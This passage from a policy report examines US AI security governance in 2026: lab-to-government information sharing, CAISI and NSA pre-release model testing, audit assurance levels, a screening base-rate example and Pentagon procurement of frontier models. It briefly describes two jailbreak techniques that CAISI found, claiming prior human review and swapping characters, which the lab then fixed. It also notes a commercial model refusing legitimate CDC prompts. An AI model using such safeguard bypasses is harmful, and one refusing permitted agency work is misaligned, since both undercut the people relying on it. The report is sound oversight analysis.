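Her proposed firewall matters most to the labs. It would bar officials from using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would keep the center out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing. She doesn't define the rule precisely enough. If a lab reports a user who seems to be preparing an attack, the purpose is to have somebody stop that user, so the firewall would have to let the police act against the user while protecting the lab. It would also have to cover cases where the lab itself has been careless.

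A firewall around the center's files would also have made little difference in June. Jassy went directly to a cabinet secretary, and such a firewall does not restrict officials who learn the same information elsewhere.

Hersman points to the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for oversight. The government set it up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to combine agencies' intelligence, and it operates under written rules for handling information about Americans. It is less useful as a model for working with companies, because it mainly connects agencies to one another. Hersman would go further and give the labs a share in running her proposed center.

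### Antitrust, export controls and safe harbors

Even willing labs face legal risks, and the risks depend on who receives the information and what it concerns.

Sharing information can create antitrust risk for rival labs, because competitors who exchange prices or release plans can end up coordinating, and a court may treat the exchange as part of an illegal agreement. In 2014, when companies feared that sharing information about cyberattacks would get them into similar trouble, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. A competitor can learn very little about prices or business plans from a malware signature, for example.

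Hersman cites the statement as a precedent. It is a good one for sharing information about jailbreaks and attempted thefts of model weights, but it covers only cybersecurity and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Its reasoning also applies less well to some findings about AI, because news that a rival's unreleased model has a dangerous new ability reveals something about how advanced the model is, and perhaps about when it will go on sale.

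Hersman suggests that labs could lower the risk by sending their data to the center, which would remove names and combine the data. The Frontier Security Institute plans a cross-lab synthesis based on the same idea. Labs would not receive one another's raw files, but because there are only a handful of frontier labs, a well-informed reader could often guess which lab the data came from.

Export controls are the more serious obstacle, at least for biological, chemical and nuclear findings. The law restricts sharing information that could help someone build such weapons, and violations can bring civil penalties or criminal charges. A lab that tests its model for these capabilities may therefore be unable to share the results safely with a foreign colleague, let alone with a rival that has foreign staff. Hersman observes that this makes it legally safer for labs to stay silent. She thinks fixing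 the problem may require legislation, since many of the controls are poorly suited to AI companies.

The model for such legislation is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its safe harbor, a company that shares "cyber threat indicators" in the prescribed ways is protected from lawsuits and exempt from antitrust law. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Regulators may not use the indicators to punish lawful conduct, but the government may use them to prevent specific threats of death or serious harm, which is roughly the distinction that Hersman's firewall needs.

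As written, the act would not cover her center. An attempt to steal model weights would easily count as a cyber threat, and a jailbreak might, but a model's ability to provide information about pathogens would not. Congress also let the act expire for several weeks in the fall of 2025 before reviving it temporarily. A lab's lawyers would want a more durable law before they advised the lab to send the government evidence that its product is dangerous.

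### What rival labs already share

This legal risk prevents less sharing than the Frontier Security Institute's phrase "cannot legally share" implies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have been sharing findings with one another since they signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025.

The agreement covers three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out:

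- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. The forum designed its legal terms and technical system to comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets. This is a practical answer to the institute's claim, because rivals can share findings about dangerous models if they limit the subjects and uses in advance. They would run a much greater antitrust risk if they used the same meetings to compare launch dates or agree on how fast to develop new models.

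The agreement is voluntary, and xAI was not among the companies in the pilot. The forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements in security, but gives no examples that would let an outsider judge how serious the shared findings were. It has not yet connected its system to the government, and in May 2026 was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

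The forum has a reasonable explanation for the slow approach. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and depends on trust, from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about a particular event, often because the law requires it. The forum argues that companies would share less if doing so could trigger reporting duties. This is probably true, though it also suits the labs, which would rather not have those duties.

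The June shutdown suggests that the agreement has limits. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed it, and it lists jailbreaks among its subjects. Whatever the two companies discussed privately, the agreement did not prevent the finding from reaching a cabinet secretary and leading to an order within about a day.

### What the government has built

IAPS proposed one of several designs available to the government. It would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. ODNI would collect the classified threat reports, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would gather reports from labs and outside testers. ODNI would combine both sets of reports and send warnings to the agencies that defend networks, to AI officials across the government and to industry.

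This plan needs fewer new institutions than Hersman's, because each side would keep its existing contacts. But labs would not help run it, and most of their information would pass through CAISI before it reached anyone who could compare it with intelligence. The two proposals may be more similar than they look, because the National Counterterrorism Center, Hersman's model, is part of ODNI, and she leaves open where her own center would sit.

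ODNI has since gained a larger role in AI, though not quite this one. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The chairman of the FTC leads it with him (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups. The pairing of Clayton and the FTC chairman could be useful, since the FTC is one of the two agencies that would have to update the 2014 antitrust statement. But consulting so many groups is quite different from having analysts compare files in a secure room.

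Section 2(d) of the executive order directed the Treasury secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director. Labs and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to prevent duplicate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws participants found, decide which were most urgent and help distribute the fixes.

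The White House launched its AI vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, less than two weeks late. The program coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. A lab would ask about these first, before handing over a list of unfixed flaws. A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected the program to help organizations decide what to fix first.

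Gold Eagle has the easiest information-sharing task because it deals with software flaws. A software flaw has an owner who can fix it, and people can recognize the danger without classified intelligence. A model's biological knowledge is harder to deal with because no company can issue the others a patch for it.

The third channel comes from section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships for providing willing labs with the security help the memorandum offers. Hersman considers these partnerships too focused on cybersecurity and too ad hoc, and wanted agencies to use the 120 days to set up her center as well. The partnerships can start quickly because each requires agreement only between an agency and a lab. But two labs with separate arrangements may each see only part of a pattern, and someone at the agency has to connect the parts.

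By early December, the government had a working body for software flaws and a task force under the intelligence director. It also had private dealings with individual labs, which were more extensive than the public knew at the time. It had not announced a standing classified center of the kind Hersman describes.

### One finding, step by step

A hypothetical case shows the gaps in information sharing. Testers at a lab called Alder find that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with biology that seems better than anything they could find in a textbook.

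Alder cannot tell how bad this is because that depends on what real groups have tried and where they have failed, which the agencies keep secret. Its lawyers also worry that a written summary might itself fall under export controls, and two of the testers are foreign citizens. The legally safest course is to strengthen the model's refusals and tell nobody. The sales team would accept this because it has a launch date to meet. Many findings could go unreported outside the company for these reasons.

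Suppose Alder decides to report the finding and has to choose whom to call. Gold Eagle deals with software, and the NSA's expertise is in codes and networks. CAISI tests models for biological risks, as the next section explains, but its evaluations are unclassified. Alder calls CAISI anyway because it knows people there, and CAISI then has to find the intelligence analysts who follow biological weapons. Hersman's center would give Alder one place to call. Otherwise, the finding could wait for weeks while officials in three departments each assume that someone else is handling it.

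An analyst eventually reads it and realizes that the model's help would solve the exact problem that has held up a hostile group. This makes the finding urgent but also harder to discuss, because a frank reply would reveal what the agency knows about the group. The analyst drafts a tear line advising labs to make models refuse this type of help however users phrase the request. The agency that collected the intelligence must approve the wording. If it cuts too much, Alder will learn nothing new from the advice.

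As happened with Amazon's jailbreak in June, a senior official might also hear the news and demand that Alder withdraw its other models. Alder's rivals would then have a reason not to report a similar problem.

Those rivals still need a warning, since models built in similar ways may have the same ability. Alder could immediately warn its fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers biological capabilities. The forum has been working out how much to tell different audiences; its *Publications* include a March 2025 brief on reporting tiers for biological safety tests. But that warning would not reach labs outside the forum, and Alder could not include the classified part even if one of its own staff had heard it.

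The agency could instead warn every lab without naming Alder. Rivals could easily guess the source, particularly if Alder then delayed its launch without giving a reason. A rival also has a motive not to look very hard for the same problem, because finding it would mean delaying its own launch. No official in this chain has clear authority to make it look. Unless the rivals report back, the agency won't know whether they looked or what they found.

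### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A real case from late 2026 went better than Alder's for much of its course, without any intermediary. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve, and the models' work showed that some of these were easier than experts had believed.

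*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI directly that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer, and the news stayed secret for months.

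On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reported that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's push the same day.

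Three days later, the two labs said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they were withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and would move their own systems to the newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

This is strong evidence that direct contact can work. Labs volunteered an alarming finding about unreleased models, the agency with the right experts received it, and defenders got a coordinated warning before any known attack. Antitrust law did not stop two rival labs from issuing a joint statement about their research. Direct contact worked partly because the labs' interests coincided with the public's. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and the weaknesses were not in their own products. A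 lab has more to lose by disclosing that its own model helps with bioweapons.

Disclosure also had a downside for the labs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The same sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require AI industry researchers to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

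If the reports are right, the labs told the government about a danger and then had to stop the work that had revealed it. The government may have had good reasons. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research, VandeHei reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that such decisions belonged to the government, but one source described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Experts also warned that a clearance rule could shut foreign researchers out of work they had written themselves, a problem similar to the one the June order raised for foreign staff.

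A pause is much milder than an order to withdraw two products. But it still affects the decision Hersman's firewall is supposed to influence, because a lab deciding whether to report will consider what happened to the last lab that reported.

The public was told much less than the NSA. Neither the government nor the labs named the affected algorithms, and many people confused the secret findings with papers Anthropic had published on November 30 about a different type of cryptography. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the process "messy and confusing". Experts had to infer from hints which algorithms were affected. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main types of web encryption were affected, while a former senior NSA official told them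 they were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value, according to Wheatley.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, blames the secrecy and the choice of messenger. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) argues that the government should brief academic cryptographers and let them talk, and that the standards agency NIST should speak for it instead of the NSA. NIST had published one short statement, which named no algorithms. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness quiet. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows whether the agency's offensive or defensive side is making the decisions.

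Soghoian's complaint is the best argument in this episode for an outside body. A few trusted cryptographers with access to the findings could have told banks and software makers which systems to replace first, but they would have needed permission, and the labs and the NSA had agreed to withhold the details for the time being. By his account, some outsiders did know the details but had promised to keep them secret, and an intermediary under the same promise would also have stayed silent.

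Cryptography is also unusually well suited to direct contact between labs and the government. The NSA employs many mathematicians and has studied codes for decades, so the labs did not have to explain why the discovery mattered. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. Alder's biological finding would go to a government whose biology experts are spread across several departments, and few of them will have worked with a frontier model.

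## Testing models for national security uses

Officials may want to know whether a model could help an adversary do harm, for example by planning an attack on a power grid. They would need different tests to learn whether it works well enough for a particular mission, such as sorting intelligence reports.

Testers looking for danger try to find the most a model can do, so they turn off its safeguards, give it good tools and treat a single success as a warning. Testers judging a model for a mission need to test the version analysts will use, safeguards included, and run it many times on ordinary work, because the failure rate matters more than the best result. The same behavior can count as good in one test and bad in the other. For example, a refusal to discuss nerve agents is reassuring in a public product but makes the model useless to an analyst who studies chemical weapons.

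In cybersecurity the two questions overlap, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is both dangerous and useful. The NSA has been testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defenses of US military networks and has examined how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

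CAISI and the NSA do most of the government's known testing for danger. The agency that wants to use a model is mostly left to determine whether it suits the mission, and it starts at a disadvantage. The Pentagon writes the specification for a new aircraft and watches the manufacturer build it, but it receives a frontier model as a finished product. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" this technology.

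### CAISI's agreements with five labs

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI can test the five companies' models before release and study them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

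Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. These are the right versions for judging danger, since users may get around the safeguards and anyone who steals the model's weights can remove them. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons expert could try questions that CAISI's own staff would not know to ask.

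SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) proposes judging evaluations by whether they change what labs release, which is a better measure than how many are completed. In the one example it gives, CAISI found in earlier work with Anthropic that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. That is a real improvement, but a modest one for 40 evaluations, and outsiders can't tell whether the others led to more.

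The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI did publish some of its work, including evaluations that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to allow the research to be published where possible and to let CAISI and the NSA work together, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). A program office could use published results to choose between models as easily as a private company could.

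Labs can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot block a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The agreements also leave out Meta, which CNAS counts among the five leading frontier labs, although the article describes the five participating companies as all of the major ones.

CAISI also has trouble hiring. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to direct the center. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a lab, so a rule against such connections would exclude many of the best candidates. A nonprofit intermediary would hire from the same small group.

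### The NSA's threshold and the 30-day window

Defense One (2026) reported that the administration was debating in May whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee model evaluations. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in cybersecurity but did not abolish CAISI's program.

Section 3 of the order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, designates a model a "covered frontier model". The deadline was August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On August 3, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it kept the document secret (Wang,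 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Under the order, a lab developing a model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the lab can offer the 30-day access, and it works with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next. The partners get it early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have a similar tool. Elsewhere, the order's Federal Register text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models.

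The 30 days are a maximum, so a lab could offer a week and still take part. They also come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. A lab has to ask whether its model is above a threshold that it may not be able to see. Publishing the test would show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA and let labs train their models to score just below the threshold, but secrecy makes it hard for labs to plan a release.

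In August the White House told major developers that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

The NSA wants access to more than the covered models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. An ordinary account would help an analyst at work, but a tester would learn little from it about what the model can do without safeguards. Kosiba did not disclose whether any lab had given the NSA an unreleased model.

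His remark also shows that the NSA has several interests in the same model. It would judge how dangerous the model is, use it to defend networks, and perhaps use it to break into foreign ones. An agency with all three jobs may learn more from its tests than a civilian office would. It may also have reasons to withhold its findings from the companies that need to fix the flaws.

By December the testing seemed to have gone further than the order suggests. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models, and this is one outlet's reporting. It is also unclear what rejecting a model means in a voluntary program, but the June shutdown of Anthropic's models had already shown that the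 government has other ways to apply pressure.

None of these cyber tests would show whether a model suits a particular mission. Section 5(f) of NSPM-11 comes closer, giving the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The methods were due in early October, and the memorandum requires their publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

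The White House text defines two of the qualities that such methods should measure. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to keep performing when conditions change, including under conditions its makers did not intend it for. Under both definitions, someone must still specify the mission's requirements and conditions.

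NIST has begun to measure performance on the civilian side. In July it announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that NIST supplies exclusively for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Fresh data should make it harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers in training. But agencies still have to judge what a good grade in a general area means for a particular mission.

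### From a benchmark score to a mission

According to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA wants AI to help its analysts search very large collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster". A hypothetical version of that job shows what an intermediary could add.

Suppose a model screens 100,000 reports, of which 100 matter. In tests it was right 95 percent of the time, both on reports that mattered and on those that did not. It will flag 95 of the 100 important reports and miss five. It will also flag 5 percent of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The analysts will receive 5,090 flags, of which only 95, or about 1.9 percent, are correct.

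The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reports that are important, s is the share of important reports that the model flags, and f is the share of unimportant reports that it flags. In the example, p is 0.001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. False alarms far outnumber correct flags because there are 999 unimportant reports for every important one.

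A lab could easily make the same model look better by testing it on a benchmark with equal numbers of important and unimportant reports, where 95 percent of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this percentage falls for the same model as important reports become rarer.

| Important reports in 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
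| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent of the reports correctly but find none of the important ones.

The model can still be useful, because it cuts the number of reports to read by about 95 percent and keeps most of the relevant ones. So the program office should first ask what happens after a flag. If an analyst spends five minutes on each flagged report, reading them all takes about 424 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for reading every report. If 100,000 new reports arrive every week, the office needs about 11 full-time analysts to read the flagged ones, which may be worthwhile. If each flag instead led automatically to surveillance of the person named in the report, the agency would surveil people because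 of 4,995 mistaken flags.

Next, the office should ask whether the five missed reports are random or all in one dialect that the model reads badly. A hostile group that learned how the model works could also word its messages so that the model misses them. An average score would not show either problem, so the office needs the results broken down by language, source and type of report, and a test in which people try to fool the model.

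It also needs to know how many important reports the 95 percent is based on. If the test included only 20 and the model caught 19, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. At that rate, it would miss 25 reports in the example instead of five.

Many screening systems score each report and flag those above a cutoff, so the office can ask for results at several cutoffs to see how the errors change. Suppose a stricter cutoff catches 80 of the 100 important reports and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the rest, or about 500. Nearly 14 percent of the flags would then be correct, but the agency would miss 20 important reports. That might suit an office with three analysts but be unacceptable for one looking for warnings of an attack. The office should also compare the model with the keyword search or human screening it already uses, since those miss important reports too.

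The lab knows how it ran the test, which version it used and whether the cutoff can be changed, while the agency knows its own reports, how many analysts it has and how bad a miss would be. An intermediary could bring these facts together without learning any secrets by getting the detailed results from the lab, preparing a table like the one above for several cutoffs, and letting the agency find its own row in private.

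Finding the right row may be difficult, however, because an agency doesn't know how many important reports it has overlooked. To estimate the total, analysts would have to read a random sample, and a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five important reports. An intermediary could design the sampling but could not read the reports itself.

The arithmetic is also standard. Doctors use it to interpret screening tests for rare diseases, and the NSA's mathematicians don't need an outside body to explain it. A small program office might need that help, and even a well-staffed one may struggle to get detailed results from a lab. The Frontier Security Institute planned its testing framework for roughly this purpose. But screening is an easy case because it repeats thousands of times and people can usually agree afterwards on the right answers. Neither is true when a commander asks a model for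 advice on a crisis, so error rates will not settle whether to trust the model.

### Who checks the NSA's tests

The NSA helps write the test for covered frontier models, and its director decides which models cross the threshold. This combination of roles prompted the Federation of American Scientists to ask for an outside check. A dangerous model would reach the public without the extra scrutiny if the threshold were too high, and the government would spend the time of its few testers on harmless models if it were too low.

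Under the order, the NSA writes the benchmarks jointly with the Treasury and CISA. But if VandeHei is right that only the NSA has the staff to test top models, the other two are in a poor position to correct the NSA.

For that check, the federation suggests four FFRDCs that the Pentagon could name as assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs and have no stake in whether a model is covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before officials authorize them for government use.

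This would make the assessors independent of the labs, but they also need to be independent of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says these centers depend on federal support, and says only that their close tie to a sponsor is "presumed" to help them give objective advice. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on the federation's list, so that center would be an awkward choice to criticize the NSA's work. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute have sponsors elsewhere in the Pentagon and would be better choices, though the NSA is part of the Pentagon too.

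The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the four centers are already equipped for the work and under contract to the Pentagon. The time needed depends on what the centers check. They could review the benchmark to see whether its tasks resemble real attacks and whether two teams testing the same model get the same score. They could do this between releases without delaying any lab. If they also had to assess every new model, they would have to share a window of at most 30 days with the NSA.

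The proposal mainly describes reviewing standards, which is the more practical version. Disputes over individual models could still arise, but a lab that disagreed with a decision would at least know that someone else had examined the test.

The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would depend on what a company does. At present, a water utility cannot look up whether it might qualify, and a company that the government turns down has no public standard to appeal to. NIST has little reason to wait, because publishing these criteria would reveal much less than publishing the benchmarks.

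### What outside testers can see

A tester's conclusions depend on how much of the model the lab reveals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report they wrote for RUSI, a British defense think tank, with support from Google.

- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. They get only basic documentation.
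- With gray-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They can train it further on their own data, and they get more detail about its training and safeguards.
- With white-box access, they can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the lab's own test results.

More access to a model makes a negative test result more convincing. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack in a black-box test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. With gray-box access, the testers can train the model on examples of the task and see whether the ability appears.

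Giving testers more access to a model also exposes more of it to theft. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, someone rebuilding its capabilities, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test ends. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. Their study leaves out government testers, but those testers face the same problem, since a testing office that holds several labs' unprotected models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

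Protecting the tests is even harder. Testers don't want the lab to see them, because it could train its next model to pass, and the questions in classified benchmarks may be secret. The NSA therefore has good reason to want the model on its own computers, but the lab has good reason not to hand over the weights. Engineers have tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, including in a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

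That trial appears in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which gives the fullest account of how much confidence different kinds of scrutiny justify. Its four "assurance levels" cover the lab's records, staff and computing hardware as well as its models.

| Assurance level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
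| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the lab hides |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; internal records; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
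| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; power to examine anything | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

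In January 2026, only the lowest level was clearly achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to be possible by mid-2026, and thought the third and fourth might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. Many of them work for organizations that test or audit AI and would gain from more demand for that work, but they openly describe what cheap audits miss.

By their measure, the order's 30-day window allows little more than limited assurance. CAISI's tests are stronger in some respects because it has access to models without safeguards and can retest them after release. But a month is too short to find out whether a lab has hidden something.

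A level 1 audit might conclude that a three-week test through the lab's online interface found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This may be shortened to "the model is safe" by the time it reaches a busy official. An intermediary that summarized the finding would have to state that the test lasted three weeks and that the testers had limited access.

These levels measure confidence in a lab's safety and security, so even the highest would not show that a model can sort intelligence reports. But two of the errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about also apply to mission tests. Auditors may examine a lab's best-known model while the customer uses another version, such as one made for the government with different safeguards. Or they may examine the right version, but the lab then changes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some requests to a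 cheaper model. In the screening example, any of these changes could alter the number of false alarms.

A result that was accurate on the day of the test can therefore mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An agency can apply that rule only if the lab reports each change, so the agency needs a contract that requires the lab to do so.

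## Buying frontier models

A contract can require a lab to report every change to its model, but an agency that uses the model often has no contract with the lab. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners, and defense contractors built Claude into their own products. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The litigation provides an unusually detailed account of how the Pentagon obtains a frontier model and how its relationship with the developer can go badly wrong.

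### From the lab to the agency

When an agency buys through a partner, it pays a cloud company or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and hires the others), and the partner accepts the lab's terms. This is quick because the partner usually already has a contract and approved computers. But the people using the model may never have read the terms. By January 2026, the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted let users use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

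An intermediary could help buyers with little effort by setting out each lab's terms side by side in words that a program office would use. It could also tell them which version of a model they are getting. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic, though Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the fix. A one-page comparison of the versions might have prevented the problem.

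The Pentagon also deals with labs directly. The four awards it made in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, but the sums committed at the start may have been far smaller. The Pentagon committed about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the award.

That notice described the award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Congress exempted such agreements from most ordinary purchasing rules, partly to attract companies that had never worked for the Pentagon. The two sides can negotiate nearly every term, and if the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the company can receive a production contract without competing again. An ordinary contract includes many standard protections, but here the buyer gets only those it thinks to ask for. This tends to favor the lab, which usually knows more about the product. An intermediary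 could give program offices a list of terms to request, such as notice of model changes and access to detailed test results.

Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates for the whole government. GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. GSA also has an agreement with CAISI on procurement testing. If that testing produces usable comparisons of vendors, an outside body would need to offer something more, perhaps tests built around a particular agency's mission.

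The Pentagon made further deals in 2026 for its classified networks. OpenAI announced one on February 27 without giving its value, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

### Approval and updates

Before a model can be used with classified data, the government has to approve both the company and the computers the model runs on. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon separately authorized Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified data, known as FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. Secret data requires a further approval, Impact Level 6.

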